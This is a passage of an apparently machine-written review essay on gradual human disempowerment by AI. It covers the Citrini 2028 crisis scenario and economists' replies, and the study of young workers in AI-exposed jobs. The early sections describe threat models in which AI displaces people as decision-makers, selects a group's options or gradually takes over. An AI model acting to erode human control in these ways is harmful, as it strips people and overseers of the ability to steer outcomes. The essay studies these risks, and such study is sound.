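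*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a more direct remedy, in which each citizen would hold a key to a portion of computing power that nobody else could activate. Citizens could use their portion or lease it out, and withholding it would work somewhat like a strike. But a state able to issue the keys might also be able to cancel them. Money may not be enough in any case. *What is Work For?* (2026) examines why welfare payments have failed to stop workers displaced by technology from drifting to populist parties, and looks for the answer in what work gives people besides pay.

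**Aligned assistants could strengthen citizens.** An aligned assistant is one that reliably does what its user wants. Kulveit and colleagues propose something similar, AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests and keep pace with automated negotiations. They say this would not be enough, because every assistant could follow its instructions while competition still pushed firms and governments to cut people out. This reply is sound, but it doesn't show how much such delegates would help, which depends on whether ordinary citizens can get systems as capable as those that companies and ministries use.

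The fullest published critique of this argument is *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) by Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe only feedback that makes things worse and treat the public as onlookers. He expects organised resistance and different outcomes across countries, with the European Union perhaps better able than the United States to cushion job losses. His examples of resistance range from the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. The screenwriters won some of those rules, but soldiers defeated the Luddites, which shows that a government can overcome resistance without automation.

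Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who spend several pages on why checks between the economy, culture and the state might fail. They also argue that any country holding back would fall behind, so the most powerful economies would be the ones where people had the least influence. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could instead provoke serious conflict between people who depend on it and people it has pushed aside. That would make a gradual loss of human influence less likely and violent disorder more likely.

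### Attempts to measure it

Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators, including AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the proportion of popular content that people create, and the complexity of legislation. None has an agreed danger level. Even complete data would be hard to interpret, because AI can increase a person's influence as well as replace it, and the same statistic may include both effects.

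Later work has mostly studied smaller versions of the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for what it calls situational disempowerment in people's real conversations with chatbots. It links this to the larger argument by proposing that if teams of people and AI produce work that departs from human values but is cheaper or better than what people produce alone, competition will cause such work to spread. This is plausible, but it is a hypothesis about markets that conversation records can't test.

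*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) is a formal model of one person who takes advice from an AI. It builds on the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power as the ability to change what another person would otherwise have done, where a bigger change means more power. The model needs a baseline, *T*₀, for how things would go without the AI's influence, and a number, *ε*, for the share of behaviour in which the person complies. It also covers a less visible kind of power, removing options before the person chooses. It leaves out a third kind, shaping what the person wants, which matters most to the argument about companions and culture.

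Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon of the research organisation RAND have modelled groups that make decisions. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux explains that people could lose control if AI replaces them as decision-makers, joins the group that decides, or chooses which options the group sees. He suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. Both measures are practical, since a hospital or a bank could start recording them now. A low override rate, though, could mean either that people have stopped thinking or that the advice is good.

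Loss of control is hard to define for a whole society. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future, but notes that humanity has no central authority and no explicit goals. Nobody has measured this capacity, so its loss is hard to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that no formal framework yet clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone.

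### The idea in late 2026

By autumn 2026 the idea had reached a general audience. On 19 October, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* described it as possibly the hardest AI catastrophe to stop and quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem". A month earlier, Krueger, who now runs a nonprofit concerned with society-wide risks from AI, had said in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that as AI automates more of society, "we are handing over more and more power to it".

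In a lecture at Harvard that month, Ball said that much of the AI industry already accepts that machines will replace people as the driving force of society, because it sees this as inevitable rather than good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He urged his audience to reject that view. His account is one insider's impression of his colleagues, and is little evidence of how likely the outcome is. But if he is right about them, the people best placed to slow this replacement have a reason not to try.

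On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and accepted that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But OpenAI earns more as its customers hand over more of their work, so keeping to those limits would go against its commercial interest.

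## The "2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" scenario

In *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, the investment research firm Citrini (2026) imagines companies replacing their staff with AI and losing customers as a result, because those staff had also been buying what companies sell. The economy in this scenario still needs people as customers, unlike the one Kulveit and colleagues worry about. The firm published the piece on 22 February 2026 in the form of a memo written on 30 June 2028. Alap Shah, a co-author from outside the firm, supplied the idea. By the memo's date, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. The preface calls this "a scenario, not a prediction".

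The memo uses two of the four channels, job loss and, towards the end, political division, but not false information or AI companions. It is useful for the collapse argument because it traces the financial effects of layoffs through mortgages to the Treasury, with enough figures for a reader to check the sums.

### The displacement spiral

In the scenario, the crisis starts in business software. AI coding tools improve sharply in late 2025, allowing companies to build rough copies of software they rent. Few need to, because the threat is enough to win a discount. One purchasing manager gets 30% off a contract whose seller had expected to raise the price by 5%. ServiceNow, a real company that charges large firms for each employee who uses its software, also loses sales when its customers cut jobs. Customers that lay off 15% of their staff cancel 15% of their licences. ServiceNow then lays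 off 15% of its own workforce and spends the savings on AI.

Citrini expects the same to happen at any company with many office workers. Companies lay people off and spend part of the savings on AI. The laid-off workers spend less, so other companies lose sales, buy more AI to protect their profits and lay off more staff. Citrini calls this the human intelligence displacement spiral and claims it has no natural brake. In an ordinary recession, the cause corrects itself. For example, builders who have put up too many houses stop, interest rates fall and building resumes. In the memo, the cause is AI, which keeps improving.

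This explanation mixes a feedback loop with the steady effect of improving AI. If AI gets better every quarter, companies may lay off more people every quarter even if spending never falls. The loop adds to job losses only if lower spending causes layoffs that better AI would not have caused anyway. A company that can save money by replacing staff has reason to do so even in a boom, though a slump may lead it to do so sooner. There is some precedent for this, since American firms have cut routine office and factory jobs mostly during recessions.

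In the memo, displaced workers move into lower-paid work. A Salesforce product manager who earned $180,000 loses her job, searches for six months and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. Enough people do the same to push down pay for existing drivers, and then self-driving cars start to take that work as well.

The memo's best-known phrase is "ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. Its example is a cluster of chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan but buys nothing. Someone still receives the money paid for that work, so ghost GDP can only mean that the money goes to people or companies that spend less of it than the workers would have.

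### Who receives the money

An example in the memo can be used to test this. A company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million, so its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million. Of the $30 million the workers lose, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and $15 million stays with the company, which can keep it as profit or pass it on to customers through lower prices. Total spending therefore falls only if the recipients spend a smaller share of the money than the workers did.

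Suppose the workers spent 90% of their pay, so that they now spend $27 million less. The effect on total spending depends on the others:

| | Change in income | Weak spending | Middle case | Investment boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | −$30M | −$27M | −$27M | −$27M |
| AI suppliers | +$15M | +$7.5M | +$15M | +$22.5M |
| Company's owners or customers | +$15M | +$1.5M | +$4.5M | +$13.5M |
| Total | 0 | −$18M | −$7.5M | +$9M |

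In the weak case, the AI suppliers spend half of their new revenue and the owners spend 10% of their new profit. In the middle case, the suppliers spend all of their new revenue on chips, electricity, buildings and staff, and the owners spend 30% of their new profit. In the boom, the suppliers borrow to build data centres and spend $1.50 for every new dollar of revenue, while the company cuts its prices and its customers spend 90% of what they save.

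The percentages are only illustrations, but the boom is plausible in the short run. *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), a reply to the memo by the large trading firm Citadel Securities, estimates that AI investment in 2026 was running at about $650 billion, or 2% of US output. In the memo, technology companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres while the rest of the economy shrinks. Some of that money would go to chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea, whose economies do well in the memo, and would not directly support American demand. But well-paid office workers probably save more than 10% of their salaries, and many of them would find other work, so $27 million may overstate the cut in their spending.

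The table also shows how strongly companies would have to react for the spiral to sustain itself. In the middle case, each dollar of pay that AI replaces lowers spending by 25 cents. For the loop gain to reach 1, each dollar of lost sales would have to push companies into replacing another $4 of pay that they would otherwise have kept. In the weak case, the threshold is about $1.70. Knock-on effects, such as restaurant owners spending less because they have lost customers, would lower these thresholds. If these effects increased lost sales by half, the thresholds would fall to about $2.70 and $1.10. The memo's spiral depends on how strongly companies react, but the memo doesn't estimate this.

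The memo does estimate an earlier link, claiming that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary (non-essential) spending by 3% to 4%. By its own figures, white-collar workers account for about 75% of such spending, so if 2% of them lost their jobs and stopped it entirely, it would fall by 1.5%. The rest of the drop would have to come from unusually big spenders losing their jobs or from people who still have jobs cutting back out of fear. Citrini describes both effects, but the memo gives no evidence that they are large enough to make up the difference.

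### From lost salaries to bad loans

The first loans to fail are loans to software companies. Private credit, or lending by investment funds instead of banks, had grown from under $1 trillion in 2015 to more than $2.5 trillion by 2026, and much of it paid for buyouts of such companies. Citrini's main example is Zendesk, a customer-service software firm. Investors bought it in 2022 for $10.2 billion, including about $5 billion in private loans, and the lenders assumed its subscription income would continue. In the memo, AI agents take over customer service, Zendesk breaks the terms of its loans in September 2027, and lenders mark the debt down to 58 cents on the dollar.

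Losses like this should be survivable because private credit funds lock up their investors' money for years, so investors can't withdraw it in a panic as bank depositors can. But several of the biggest fund managers own life insurers and invest policyholders' retirement savings in loans the managers arranged. Apollo, for example, owns the insurer Athene. Some insurers have also passed risks to sister companies in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, so when loans fail, nobody can quickly tell who bears the loss. In the scenario, regulators then require insurers to hold more capital against private loans. The insurers have to raise money or sell assets into a falling market, and share prices crash in November 2027.

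The damage depends on how much of their own capital the insurers have. Fund managers in the memo report that software makes up 7% to 13% of their assets. If every software loan fell to 58 cents on the dollar, a portfolio with 13% in software would lose about 5.5% of its value. A pension fund could absorb that, but an insurer with $8 of its own capital for every $100 of assets would lose about two-thirds of that capital. This is close to a worst case because it assumes every software loan does as badly as the memo's record default.

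The larger danger is the $13 trillion that Americans owe on their homes. The borrowers in the memo put down 20%, had excellent credit records and lost their income later, whereas many mortgages in 2008 were bad from the start. By June 2028 house prices have fallen in a year by 11% in San Francisco, 9% in Seattle and 8% in Austin. Late payments are rising in such places, but the national average is still within its normal range. Citrini says this is not yet a mortgage crisis, and expects that a full one would bring the total fall in share prices to about 57%, as in the crash of 2007 to 2009.

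A borrower who put down 20% can still sell the house and repay the loan after house prices fall 11%, so losing a salary need not lead to a default. But forced sales would push prices down further, and a second 11% fall would leave a recent buyer owing slightly more than the house was worth. According to the memo, a central bank could relieve the financial half of the crisis by cutting interest rates and buying bad debt, but this would not bring the jobs back.

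### Tax receipts and deadlock

Most federal revenue comes from taxes on pay. In the scenario, receipts in early 2028 are running 12% below the Congressional Budget Office's projections, just as more people need help. The shortfall is plausible if the memo's other numbers are right. Workers' share of national output falls from 56% in 2024 to 46%. If the government collects about 30 cents in income and payroll tax on each dollar of a professional's salary and at most 21 cents on each dollar of profit, moving a tenth of national output from pay to profit would reduce revenue by about 1% of output, or roughly 5% of receipts. A recession and corporate tax avoidance could account for the rest of the shortfall.

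A shortfall of this size wouldn't force the federal government to stop helping people. Its receipts fell by about 17% in the 2009 fiscal year, and it borrowed to cover the loss while increasing its spending. Citrini agrees that the United States would not default, because it prints the currency it borrows in. States have much less room to borrow, since nearly all must balance their budgets. In the memo, investors begin to doubt whether states that rely on income tax can repay their debts.

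Political disputes block a government rescue. The administration considers a "Transition Economy Act", which would pay displaced workers directly, funded partly by a tax on AI computing. A bolder bill, the "Shared AI Prosperity Act", would give the public a share of the returns from AI. The right calls the payments Marxism and warns that the tax would help China, while the left suspects that the big AI companies have written the tax to suit themselves. The argument gets worse as a presidential election approaches, and protesters block the entrances to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks.

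This is the memo's only clear link between two channels. Job loss feeds political division, which blocks government action that could slow job loss. The evidence from recent history is mixed. In March 2020, also in an election year, a divided Congress passed about $2 trillion in pandemic relief within weeks. Citrini argues that everyone expected the pandemic to end, whereas workers replaced by AI might need help indefinitely. Factory workers who lost jobs to Chinese imports also had lasting losses, and they received far less help.

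Even with the rescue blocked, the memo doesn't describe societal collapse. Citrini writes that "repricing is not the same as collapse" and that the economy can find a new balance. Unemployment in the scenario is about the same as in October 2009 and well below the nearly 15% of April 2020. Congress is debating, taxes are coming in, and the memo mentions no breakdown of policing, hospitals or the food supply. An argument for collapse based on the memo would have to add a trigger or assume that the spiral continues for years.

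### Replies from economists

Frank Flight, who wrote the reply for Citadel Securities, argues that the spiral does have a brake. Replacing office workers on this scale would need vastly more computing power, and the extra demand would push up its price. Once a task costs more to do by machine than by hand, companies will stop replacing people. How soon this happens depends on how much cheaper AI is than the workers it replaces, and the memo's figures for this are inconsistent. In one passage, an AI agent does the work of a $180,000 product manager for $200 a month, so AI would have to become 75 times more expensive before the manager was cheaper. In the company example, $15 million of AI replaces $30 million of pay, so a doubling of the price would wipe out the saving. Flight does not estimate how far prices would rise, and the cost of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly.

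He also argues that new technologies spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as the easy uses run out. As evidence, he cites survey data in which daily use of AI for work looked "unexpectedly stable". Later surveys fit his view, since the share of US working hours spent using generative AI fell over the summer of 2026. But such surveys measure the time people spend using AI, so an agent that did a whole job without supervision would hardly show up in them.

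Lower prices would also slow the downturn, though the memo treats several examples of them as damage. In its scenario, AI agents shop around for insurance, cancel forgotten subscriptions, and cut the commission that home buyers' agents earn from 2.5–3% to under 1%. On a $500,000 house, that saves at least $7,500, which someone can spend on something else. Citadel Securities adds that people have always found new things to want. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that rising productivity would bring a 15-hour working week, but people chose to consume more instead.

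Citrini anticipates this reply and argues, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that AI may be able to do the new jobs too. The two sides disagree mainly on this point, and evidence from earlier machines can't settle it because those machines could do a narrower range of work.

Flight's accounting argument is weaker than it sounds. He points out that total output must equal total spending by households, companies, governments and foreign buyers, so output cannot rise while demand collapses. That is true, but the same rule holds in a recession, when output falls to match spending. The memo's scenario is consistent with the rule at first, since output is shrinking by the spring of 2027. The problem comes only later, when the memo claims that "the output is still there" and that the money has merely stopped passing through households.

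He is also too strict about what a lasting slump would require. His list includes faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, little new investment and unlimited computing power. In the company example, spending falls in two of the three cases even though AI replaces only 30% of the payroll. Spending can therefore start to fall without near-total automation, though the fall could be small and policy might reverse it.

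Gerard MacDonell of Front Harbor Macro Research relies on Say's law, the old principle that producing something creates income for somebody, who will probably spend it (Cingari, 2026, *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*). Keynes objected that people may save the income when nobody wants to borrow and invest it. MacDonell answers that the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, still has room to cut interest rates, which encourages borrowing and discourages saving. The memo does not show why rate cuts would fail. In its scenario, long-term rates fall only from 4.3% to 3.2%, far above the levels at which central banks ran out of room to cut after 2008.

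In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economist Noah Smith separates the memo's claims about which companies and jobs AI will disrupt from its claim that this disruption would crash the whole economy. He takes no position on the first. On the second, he objects that the memo has no explicit economic model, so readers can't see which assumptions produce the crash. He can think of two vaguely plausible ways an AI boom could cause one, but he considers both unlikely and thinks governments would know how to respond. His objection is fair, because working through the company example gives results from a fall of $18 million to a rise of $9 million, and the memo gives no reason to expect the fall rather than the rise.

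The most useful defence of the memo comes from an exchange between the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky and the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong, reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Kedrosky pointed to the Engels' pause, a period in Britain's industrial revolution when output per person rose while wages stagnated. Robert Allen, the economic historian who named it, told Armstrong that he thinks the United States and Britain have been in a similar pause since the early 1970s. This supports the claim that workers can miss out on growth for decades, but not the spiral, because British output kept growing throughout the original pause. An economy like that would be very unequal, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe than to a crash.

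Michael Bloch's response, *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM*, describes the same AI progress leading to prosperity. If both scenarios are coherent, the outcome depends on how much those who gain from AI spend and on what governments do, neither of which can be measured from the scenarios.

### The reaction on Wall Street

The memo came out on a Sunday. The next day, a fund that tracks American software shares fell nearly 5%, and shares in Ares, Blackstone and KKR, which manage private credit and buyouts, fell between 6% and 9%, according to Finviz, a financial data site. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

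The timing does not prove that the memo was the only cause. Five days earlier, Flight (2026) had already written in *Infl-AI-tion Risks* that fears of AI disruption were dominating markets. Smith argues in Noahpinion that professional analysts of Visa and Mastercard must have thought about AI before a blogger mentioned those companies, so investors probably sold because of mood, not news. He also notes that DoorDash fell, although anyone could have copied its app long before AI. Its profits come from its early start and its number of users. The strategist Joachim Klement, whom Cingari quotes, adds that bearish stories sell newsletters and that investors will pay more for a good narrative than for a forecast.

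James van Geelen, who founded Citrini Research in 2023, apparently meant the memo as an unlikely case. Spoken Goods' *James van Geelen on his viral AI doom scenario*, a summary of a podcast interview, gives a probability of 10% to 15%. If accurate, that is still high for a slump as deep as the one after 2008. The share sales are also a small example of how a frightening story can cause losses before any of its events happen, a link between information and the economy that the memo leaves out.

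### The memo's markers for autumn 2026

The memo dates its events, so readers can compare them with what actually happens. In the scenario, the S&P 500 is close to 8,000 by October 2026. That month a report shows US job openings below 5.5 million, down 15% in a year, with about 1.7 unemployed people for every opening. In November and December, job advertisements in software, finance and consulting fall sharply.

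A high share index would fit both the memo and the optimists' view. Ed Yardeni, one of the memo's critics in Cingari, expects the S&P 500 to reach 10,000 by the end of the decade. Job openings are a better test, because the two sides disagree about them. At 1.7 unemployed people for each of 5.5 million openings, about 9.4 million Americans would be out of work, or roughly 5.5% of the labour force. The rate was 4.28% when Citadel Securities replied in February. A rise of more than a percentage point in eight months has usually meant a recession in the United States, so the headline figures would already have looked bad in the memo's autumn, contrary to its claim that unemployment had not yet jumped.

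The published replies appeared within days of the memo, so they could test only its starting point. Citadel Securities found that job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier, and Peter Williams of 22V Research told Cingari that white-collar postings had steadied after more than two years of weakness. These findings count against the memo's claim that layoffs caused by AI began in early 2026, but they are weak evidence about the autumn, when job openings collapse in the scenario. The clearest sign of AI in actual employment figures has been among young workers in AI-exposed jobs, a much narrower group than the well-paid professionals whose spending drives the memo's spiral.

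## Young workers in AI-exposed jobs

Most of the dispute about whether AI is already destroying jobs concerns one study by three Stanford economists. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that since late 2022, American employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen in AI-exposed jobs but grown in other jobs. The economists published a first version in August 2025 and a revision a year later. Their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), also reports a 19% gap for young workers. Their data support both findings, but it is less clear how much of the gap AI caused and whether it is as large among American workers outside their data.

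### The payroll data and the exposure scores

The records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only employers with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. The records include each worker's age and pay, but about 30% of workers had no job title. Where they could, the researchers filled in the missing title with the same person's title from another month. Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by 12% with the added titles and by 8% without them.

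To score exposure, they used ratings from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who took the tasks in each occupation from a US government list. Eloundou's team asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, whether a chatbot could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. A task counts fully if a chatbot alone could do this, and by half if the chatbot would need extra software. If a chatbot alone could do this for four of a job's ten tasks, and would need extra software for four more, the job scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

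Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by score and divided them into five groups. Dishwashers and construction labourers are in the lowest group, nurses and lorry drivers in the middle one, and software developers in the highest. The scores measure what AI could speed up, so a job can rank high even if no employer uses AI for it.

### What the 19% compares

Suppose that in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI employed 1,000 people aged 22 to 25, and the other three groups also employed 1,000. By June 2026 the exposed jobs employed 890 and the others 1,100. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would also have employed 1,100, which is why the shortfall is 19%. The 19% measures how far the exposed jobs fell behind the others, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. About half of the gap comes from a fall in employment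 in the exposed jobs and the rest from growth in the others.

Older workers show no such gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment rose by 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs, so the economists reject the idea of widespread displacement. Young workers left exposed jobs no faster than before, but employers hired fewer of them. Base pay hardly changed.

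The study's best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic sorts conversations with its chatbot Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with Claude. Employment of young people fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but showed no similar decline in occupations where they mostly work with Claude. Higher interest rates or more remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. However, it is only a correlation, and the people who use Claude for a task may not be typical of those who do it for a living.

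A company might also hire fewer young people for reasons unrelated to AI, such as falling sales. To account for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same company. Their model removes any change that affected all of a company's AI-exposure groups equally in a given month. For example, a bank that stopped hiring young clerks but kept hiring young security guards would contribute to the estimate, while one that cut all its hiring by a fifth would not.

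Earlier versions of the study led with this comparison within companies, which gave a shortfall of 13% in data to July 2025 and 16% in data to September 2025. The revision leads with the simpler gap, which makes no allowance for what else was happening at each company. That gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. The 16% and 19% figures measure different things, though newspaper readers could easily take them for a rise. The economists disclose that the comparison within companies has become more sensitive to technical choices since they improved how they match job titles to exposure scores. It still points to a decline, but less precisely in some samples.

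### Remote work, interest rates and education

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that researchers have blamed AI for an effect of remote work. New employees learn from the people around them and need supervision, which is harder at a distance, so a company whose staff work from home has a reason to prefer experienced people. The jobs that people can do from home are also largely the ones that AI can help with. They ranked occupations by exposure to remote work and by exposure to AI, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order.

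Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. When they analyzed both together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank, often until they couldn't distinguish it from zero. Employers that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of junior staff than otherwise similar employers.

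Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried the same correction on the payroll data, and it made much less difference. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell 18 points behind that in the least exposed fifth, or 15 points after allowing for remote work. The gap also appears in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found an effect of AI. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler use CVs and define junior workers mainly by the post they hold, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payrolls and define young workers by age. A 24-year-old in a senior post counts as young in the payroll study but not as junior in the CV study.

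The timing of the decline makes AI a less obvious cause. The Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Frank and colleagues make a similar observation in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). The Stanford data show the same early decline, but it followed an unusual gain at the start of the pandemic. By mid-2020, young people in the most exposed jobs had gained 13 points on those in the least exposed jobs. They have since lost 30 points. The first 13, lost by November 2022, reversed the pandemic gain, and the 17 lost afterwards took them below their position in 2018 and 2019. A return to normal could explain the decline that Deming noticed, but not the later one.

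In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Deming suggests that working from home broke junior office jobs into separate digital tasks that a machine could later take over. If so, neither remote work nor AI would have had the whole effect alone, and calculating each one's share of the blame would be misleading.

Interest rates are another possible explanation, because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022 and companies hire less when borrowing costs more. The Stanford team credits this explanation to Iscenko and Millet (2026), two Google economists who reject the team's diagnosis. The 18-point gap barely changes after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates peaked. But that sensitivity was measured from rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected goods-producing industries,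 so the adjustment may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. In a February 2026 follow-up report, the Stanford economists widened their estimate of when AI's effects began to a range of 2022 to 2024, according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026).

Adjusting for education changes the gap most. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves it, from 18 points to 9. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so recent graduates may be less well prepared, in which case the smaller figure is better. Alternatively, AI may be good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, and correcting for education would then remove part of AI's effect. The payroll records can't show which is right, so 8 to 18 points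 is a fairer summary than either figure alone.

### Studies that find little or no effect

The most precise null result comes from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records of workers' earnings and hours. They found almost no effect on either two years after ChatGPT's release. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of this research, describes estimates that rule out changes larger than about 1% in any occupation, and attributes the small effects partly to time savings that averaged only about 3%. This conflicts with the Stanford study less than it might seem to, because earnings and hours describe people who have jobs, whereas the Stanford gap comes from people who weren't hired.

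In Britain, by contrast, firms with many AI-exposed jobs cut employment, mostly in junior posts, according to a study by Klein Teeselink that Lambert and Schindler describe. The study also measures exposure to AI instead of use, so remote work could confound its results.

According to *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), American payrolls in industries more exposed to AI had not fallen relative to those in other industries by the first quarter of 2026. Workplaces that were open before ChatGPT lost jobs, but no faster than between 2019 and 2022, and new workplaces added more jobs than these lost. The paper argues that industry payrolls would look the same whether AI had no effect or was only beginning to spread. The effect should appear first in the hiring of beginners, as it does in the Stanford data.

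| Study | What it measures | Data run to | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Number of Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs | June 2026 | 19% gap |
| Lambert and Schindler | Junior share of new hires in four countries | 2025 | Small or none after allowing for remote work |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Earnings and hours of Danish workers | About two years after ChatGPT | No more than about 1% |
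| *AI and the Two Margins of Work* | Payrolls of American industries | March 2026 | None visible |

Some economists doubt AI's role because young people without degrees are struggling too. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a research group in Washington, notes that unemployment has risen over three years for both young graduates and non-graduates, although non-graduates are less likely to have AI-exposed jobs. EPI blames a low hiring rate for much of the graduates' trouble. When companies neither hire nor dismiss many people, those looking for a first job suffer most. Slow hiring probably explains some of the Stanford gap, but the gap also appears in jobs usually open to young people without degrees, such as office clerk.

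The same doubt applies to how early young workers' trouble began. Employ America, another research group, points out that in September 2023 only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau they used AI. It is hard to see how so few firms could have cut hiring much by then. But a count of firms understates use, because most firms are small and many employees were using chatbots on their own.

The Stanford gap may also be larger than the national one, because ADP's clients overrepresent large companies and AI-exposed jobs. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs were only about 2 points behind those in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points in the payroll records. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20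 points. They differ most for education, health care and public administration, and a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may account for part of that difference. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau has found similar patterns by age and industry in government employment records, so the gap is unlikely to be a quirk of ADP's clients.

### The American job market in late 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment fell to its lowest rate since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers added an average of 70,000 jobs a month in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 9,700 in 2025 but well below the 166,000 of 2023 and 2024. Weekly new claims for unemployment benefit fell to 181,000, the fewest since 1969, though Thanksgiving lowered the count, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims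 for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). The Standard's *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4.0%* (2026) reports 7.7 million job openings in October, compared with fewer than 5.5 million in Citrini's scenario for that autumn.

Part of the fall in unemployment comes from a shrinking workforce. Retirements and tighter immigration have reduced the number of people looking for work, and the labour force was about 1.04 million smaller in November than a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. Some of those people may have given up looking. But even if all of them wanted jobs and couldn't find them, the unemployment rate would be 4.6%, only slightly above the 4.5% of November 2025.

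Recent graduates are doing worse than the national figures suggest. Their unemployment rate was 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, and 42% of those in work had jobs that don't usually need a degree, according to New York Fed figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). That share is close to its level over the past thirty years, so it is weak evidence of an effect from AI. According to OPB, the New York Fed also found that graduates' unemployment rose with the spread of remote jobs and that AI didn't explain the rise.

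AI is also creating work. The Los Angeles Times attributes some recent hiring in factories and construction to investment in AI. These are jobs for electricians and machine operators, so they do little for someone who trained as an accountant, but they help keep national unemployment low.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The most widely quoted count of job cuts attributed to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tracks announced job cuts. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, or 21% of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). This was 160% more than in the same months of 2025. Total announced cuts fell by 41% from a year earlier, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026).

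Such counts are fragile. In November, AI accounted for 20,992 cuts, more than 16 times as many as in October. Procter & Gamble had just announced that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, had more cuts than any other state, so this one multi-year plan probably explains much of the jump. Andy Challenger told Marketplace that Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate had "alluded to, if not explicitly tied" their cuts to AI, so attributing those jobs to AI is partly a matter of judgement.

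Employers also have reasons to give misleading explanations for job cuts. A company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient, while one that fears bad publicity may not mention AI at all. An announced cut may never happen, or may happen through retirements.

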